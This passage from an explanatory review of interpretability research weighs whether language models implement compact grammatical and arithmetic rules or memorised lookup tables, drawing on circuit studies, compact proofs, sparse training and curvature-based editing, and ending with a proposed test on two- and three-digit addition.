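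These critics can interpret the effects of animacy, the weak transfer between clauses, the German results and the large amount of text that models need as signs that models lack human grammar. The shared filler-gap mechanism is harder to reconcile with the claim that a system trained on strings of words can't acquire abstract structure. If a model learned such a mechanism from only as much language as a toddler hears, that would also weaken the argument for built-in rules.

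A generative grammarian could instead argue that models have the rule, and that animacy and frequency only interfere with its use. As with memory limits, this appeal to performance is testable only if the grammarian specifies in advance how animacy and frequency will interfere.

### Constructions instead of rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that even human language doesn't work by rules. They describe a language as a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Constructions include words, idioms and patterns with open slots. The pattern "X is the new Y" allows new sentences such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but not every noun phrase fits its slots, since "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense.

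On this account, constructions, unlike rules, are sensitive to frequency, similarity and context. Speakers can also fill a slot in a construction with an unexpected word or phrase, as in "three rest stops ago", which treats rest stops as a measure of time. Familiar combinations such as "green card" often mean more than their parts. A model that departs from a strict rule may therefore be using language as people do.

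This position fits well with graded transfer between constructions and languages, the effect of animacy, the different mechanisms for "any", and the evidence that GPT-J forms nouns by analogy with stored words. It fits less well with the three heads that serve all seven filler-gap constructions, because frequency affected when the constructions came to use those heads but not which heads they used. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for rule-like constructions as a limiting case, so one such mechanism doesn't refute their position. It would be hard to defend if most grammatical mechanisms worked equally well for common and rare constructions and for every kind of filler.

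### Grammar as a high-level description

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to the authors' critics, takes a position between these two. Futrell and Mahowald regard linguistic theory as the best available account of what speakers know, but see it as a high-level description of a system that is messy and fuzzy underneath. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in comparing grammatical structures to beliefs. A person can believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so the belief may not correspond to any particular thing in the head, but ascribing it to the person still helps predict what they will do.

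If grammar is like this, its categories should predict much of what happens inside a model, but no component has to carry out a textbook rule exactly. This fits the shared heads and the uneven transfer. It also fits the German results, because a model could follow the pattern of gender and case while relying partly on associations with particular words. Futrell and Mahowald think that requiring an exact circuit for a grammatical rule would rule out competence in brains as well.

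Some results would count against a position that accepts both regularity and exceptions, even though such a position risks being compatible with everything. Grammatical categories would lose their value as a description if a direction learned on questions worked as well on number agreement as on relative clauses. Both studies by Boguraev and colleagues included controls for this failure and didn't find it, although Mahowald is an author of both. A model that had learned the formal machinery of generative grammar would be the opposite result, and Futrell and Mahowald say they would count it as a "striking victory" for that theory.

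## Testing whether a circuit is compact

In Pythia 1B, three attention heads link fillers to gaps, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons do most of the addition in one layer. These counts are small, but they don't measure how long a full description of either mechanism would be, because the heads rely on MLP layers of unknown complexity and each neuron has thousands of weights. Whether a circuit looks more like a rule or a table can therefore depend on how researchers measure its size.

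### Components, connections, bits and proofs

The simplest measure of compactness is the number of components. But if a whole MLP layer counts as one component, that component may contain thousands of stored patterns. Counting connections between individual neurons gives a finer measure. A third measure is the number of bits needed to specify which connections exist and how strong they are. In a network with a million possible connections, specifying one takes about 20 bits, so a circuit with nine connections and 8-bit weights takes about 9 × (20 + 8) = 252 bits. A fourth measure is the length of a proof that the network gives the right answers.

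A circuit's size means little without its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full model, because researchers can shrink almost any circuit by accepting a worse match. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size is more informative than reporting a single point. As researchers add parts to the circuit, faithfulness should rise steeply and then level off if a few parts produce most of the behavior, but rise slowly if thousands of weak heuristics each contribute a little.

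*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuit sizes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, the paper looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. In the name task, for example, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On every task, larger models tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for choosing "he" or "she", 0.72 for the name task and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for choosing a year later than a given one.

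The larger circuits don't seem to implement longer rules. All but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. In the name task, models with at least 160 million parameters also used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion, but other heads took over and the algorithm stayed the same.

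A rule can therefore stay the same length while the number of components implementing it changes, so a large circuit in a large model isn't evidence of a lookup table. The correlations come from a few models in one family, on tasks that even small models can do.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Someone who understands a network's mechanism can prove how accurate it is using arguments that each cover many inputs. Without any knowledge of the mechanism, the only way to prove it is to run the network on every input, which is like checking a table entry by entry. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this difference to measure how good an explanation is.

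Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Each network's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 12, 50, 47, 3, the number 50 gets about 98 per cent of the attention. In the much harder list 50, 49, 49, 49, it still gets 53 per cent.

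The researchers turned this explanation into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes that the missing part does as much harm as it can. They estimated a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the numbers that a proof still has to take from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them:

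| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) |
| Check lists of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (about 8,000) |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the list 12, 50, 47, 3, it checks simpler lists such as 12, 50, 12, 3 and 47, 50, 47, 3. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The third proof groups all numbers well below the maximum, since they receive little attention, and assumes they have the worst possible effect on the output.

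The first proof also grows much faster than the other two as the lists get longer, just as a table grows much faster than a rule. For lists of eight numbers instead of four, the first proof would need about 34 million times as many operations, while the other two would need at most about four times as many.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a short proof counts in an explanation's favour only if it guarantees reasonable accuracy, so the method tests simplicity and accuracy together. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks whose attention scores fitted the explanation more closely.

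Failing to find a short proof is much weaker evidence of a lookup table. Small deviations from the rule may cancel out in practice, but unless we can show why, a proof has to allow for them adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues' proofs about modular addition had a milder form of this problem. In larger networks, such errors can build up across more layers.

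### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

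Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, using 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every neuron outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary model's. Removing only the neurons in these circuits severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the model depended on them.

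The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Nothing in the circuit depends on what the string contains. Its two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also have other functions.

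A second circuit, with only four connections, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one opening bracket among 10 tokens. The complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Huang and colleagues' extracted bracket program also takes an average, but it compares the result with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate.

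A compact mechanism can therefore be wrong on long inputs, just as a table can. But unlike a table's errors, its errors follow from a short description, which let the researchers predict them.

Sparse training encourages compact circuits, so finding them in sparse models shows that they are sufficient for these tasks, but not that ordinary models use them. Sparse and ordinary models both fail on long lists, which is some evidence that ordinary models count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, but describe those results as preliminary. Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser also made its predictions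 worse.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that a weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete.

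### Removing rarely used directions

A method that works on existing models relies on the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a small move of size ε, the loss rises by about

½ × curvature × ε²

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each passage depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that every passage depends on, with a curvature of 2 for each, has an average of 2. Ranking directions by average curvature should therefore put shared mechanisms at the top and individual memories at the bottom.

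Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, first tested this idea on image classifiers. They gave a tenth of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. After they removed low-curvature directions from two layers, the share of these images for which the network gave the memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share for which it gave the true label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

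They then edited three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Before the edit, the model could complete almost all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4 per cent. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
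| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, down to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Scores on a set of difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while those on computer science questions from the same collection barely changed.

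Reciting text and reasoning about logic clearly rely on different weights in this model. But the ranking reflects how widely the training text uses a direction, not how compact a mechanism is. For example, common and rare kinds of fact both require a lookup, but the edit hardly affected common kinds, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on rare kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78 per cent.

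The damage to arithmetic doesn't mean that the model stores sums, because a short procedure for adding would also have low average curvature if most text never used it. Merullo and colleagues accept that the edit may break a delicate structure for arithmetic, like the number helix.

### Facts that no rule can supply

Some knowledge has to be stored in a table. For example, someone who learns the name of LeBron James's basketball team is no closer to knowing Donovan Mitchell's. A team at Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes from their names. Ablations narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but the team could not find a readable circuit inside them.

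The researchers then argued that they shouldn't have expected a readable circuit. A circuit is readable when its intermediate steps stand for properties that many inputs share and that help to determine the answer. A pure memorisation task has no such properties. For example, many athletes are called George, and the network does represent first names, but knowing that someone is called George reveals little about their sport. The only complete description is a list of athletes and their sports. Each neuron can likewise be described as a small table of its activations for every athlete, and the network's output is the sum of these tables.

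Any network can be described on a finite set of inputs by listing its output for each one. A network that has learned a rule also has a shorter description. For example, we could list how a neuron that detects vertical edges responds to each image, but "vertical edge" summarises the list and also applies to new images.

The size of this circuit is again a poor guide to the size of the table. If the athletes were spread evenly over four sports, storing the answers would take only 3,000 bits, far fewer than 50,000 neurons could hold. The five layers also hold many other facts, and a network can spread each fact over many neurons.

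Most real facts fall between pure memorisation and a rule. English plurals usually end in -s, but a speaker has to memorise "children". The cultural origin of an athlete's name may hint at their sport, although Pythia identified athletes' sports much better than Google DeepMind's researchers thought such hints could explain. They call these cases "memorisation with rules of thumb", and expect only the rule-like part to have readable intermediate steps.

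Later work suggests that recall is less opaque than it seemed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in answers about a Gospel writer and in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. But interpretable neurons don't turn the lookup into a rule, because the model still has to store which names and clues lead to "John", and that list grows with the number of facts.

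### Explanations that fit too easily

Interchange interventions can appear to confirm a rule that a network doesn't use. To test whether a network forms a subtotal, for example, researchers need a translation between its activations and the supposed subtotal. Distributed alignment search restricts this translation to a rotation of the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

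The translation can itself perform the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. In a test on 2 + 3 + 4, it could read all three numbers from the activations, calculate 2 + 3, and write back whatever activations produce the predicted answer. The experiment would succeed even if the network never formed a subtotal. Limiting the translation to rotations prevents this, but rests on the assumption that networks encode variables as directions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow once researchers drop that assumption. Counting the translation's bits as part of the explanation would at least make its complexity visible.

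Restricting the method doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple functions of true and false values. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. One algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

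This matters less if all the surviving explanations are short. If one is a rule and another is a table that agrees with it on every tested input, researchers need inputs on which the two differ. Sentences built from one template rarely provide them. Tigges and colleagues' name task used 70 examples, and a circuit found with such sentences might depend on where the names come in the sentence rather than on which name is repeated.

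Another check is to apply the same analysis to a network with random weights. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes, learned features and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty.

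### Neurons or learned features

The size of a circuit also depends on the units being counted. Many researchers switched from neurons to the features found by sparse autoencoders, because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a long list. A circuit of 20 features may look compact, but a full description would also have to define each feature in terms of the original neurons.

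Several recent studies suggest that autoencoders may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases.

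Cammarata makes the broadest claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in today's models have an understandable role, and that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

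*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum reply by the user inneratom-ai (2026), applied a similar test to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

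Larger models are therefore more compact by one measure and less compact by the other. Neither result shows whether the models use rules or tables, because these neurons contribute to the whole prediction rather than to a single task. A larger model may use more neurons because it applies more stored facts, more rules or both. To test a particular task, researchers need a count from a circuit for that task and an estimate of how that count would grow.

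### A proposed test on two-digit and three-digit addition

A better test would first state candidate algorithms, then look for them in a model's attention patterns and internal states. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend this general approach in *Position*. The test proposed below applies it to addition and gives predictions rather than results.

The test needs a model that has a single token for every number up to 999, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs. Three-digit numbers form 320,400 ordered pairs whose sum is at most 999 and so also fits in one token.

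The first step is to state the possible rules and their rivals. For addition, the candidate rules are written addition and a periodic code like the helix. The main rival is a table of whole sums. A bag of heuristics, such as neurons that each respond to a range of 30 results, falls between a rule and a table.

**2. Predict how each one grows.**

| Mechanism | What it has to store | Two-digit | Three-digit | Growth |
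|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of sums | Pairs of numbers | 8,100 | 320,400 | 40 times |
| Periodic code | Vectors for numbers | 90 | 800 | 9 times |
| Range heuristics | Ranges of 30 results | 6 | 27 | 4.5 times |
| Written addition | Pairs of digits | 100 | 100 | None |

A table that treats 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as the same problem would be half as big but would grow just as fast. Storage limits don't rule out a lookup table, because the answers to all the three-digit sums take only about 3.1 million bits. At Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, they would fit in fewer than a million of the model's 8 billion parameters.

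**3. Find the circuit on part of the range.** The researchers would search for the smallest faithful circuit using a random half of the two-digit pairs. They would record its size, in connections and in bits, at several levels of faithfulness.

**4. Testing the unchanged circuit on the remaining sums.** The researchers would first run the circuit on the other half of the two-digit pairs, then on the three-digit pairs, without changing it. Within the two-digit range, faithfulness should hold if the model uses a shared procedure, but fall if it stores sums separately, because the search will have missed parts that only the unseen sums need. If faithfulness falls only on three-digit sums, the researchers can measure how much they have to add to the circuit to restore it and compare this growth with the table.

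**5. The search can be repeated on networks with known answers.** The first is a network of the same design with random weights. Choosing 500 neurons out of 50,000 takes about 4,000 bits of information, so the choice itself could supply part of the ability to add. If the search finds a circuit that can add inside the random network, finding one in the real model is weak evidence that the model learned that circuit. The second is a network trained on an addition table whose sums have been shuffled among the pairs. That network can only memorise, so the test should identify it as a table. A small network that has learned modular addition could serve as the example of a rule.

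An interchange intervention could then distinguish between the procedures. In 326 + 159 = 485, the last digits are 6 and 9, which add to 15. Suppose the researchers replace the model's internal signal for this pair with the signal for 2 and 3, which add to 5. Both sums end in 5, but only the first carries a 1. A model that uses written addition should now answer 475. A model that combines a last digit with a separate estimate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36 + 59, should still answer 485. To avoid fitting the result, the researchers would need to find the signal using only two-digit sums and limit the translation to a rotation.

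A circuit that spans most of the model could pass the fourth step because it leaves so little out, so its size and the scrambled control matter. A failure on three-digit sums would also need further testing, because a model might represent larger numbers differently, as GPT-J seems to, and still add them with the same neurons. The researchers could check this by fitting a small linear map from three-digit vectors to the two-digit format while keeping the rest of the circuit fixed. If that restored the correct answers, the model would be using the same adding mechanism with a different input code.

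Two ranges give only two points on a growth curve. Extending the curve to four-digit numbers would require several tokens per number, and the model might handle those with a different circuit.
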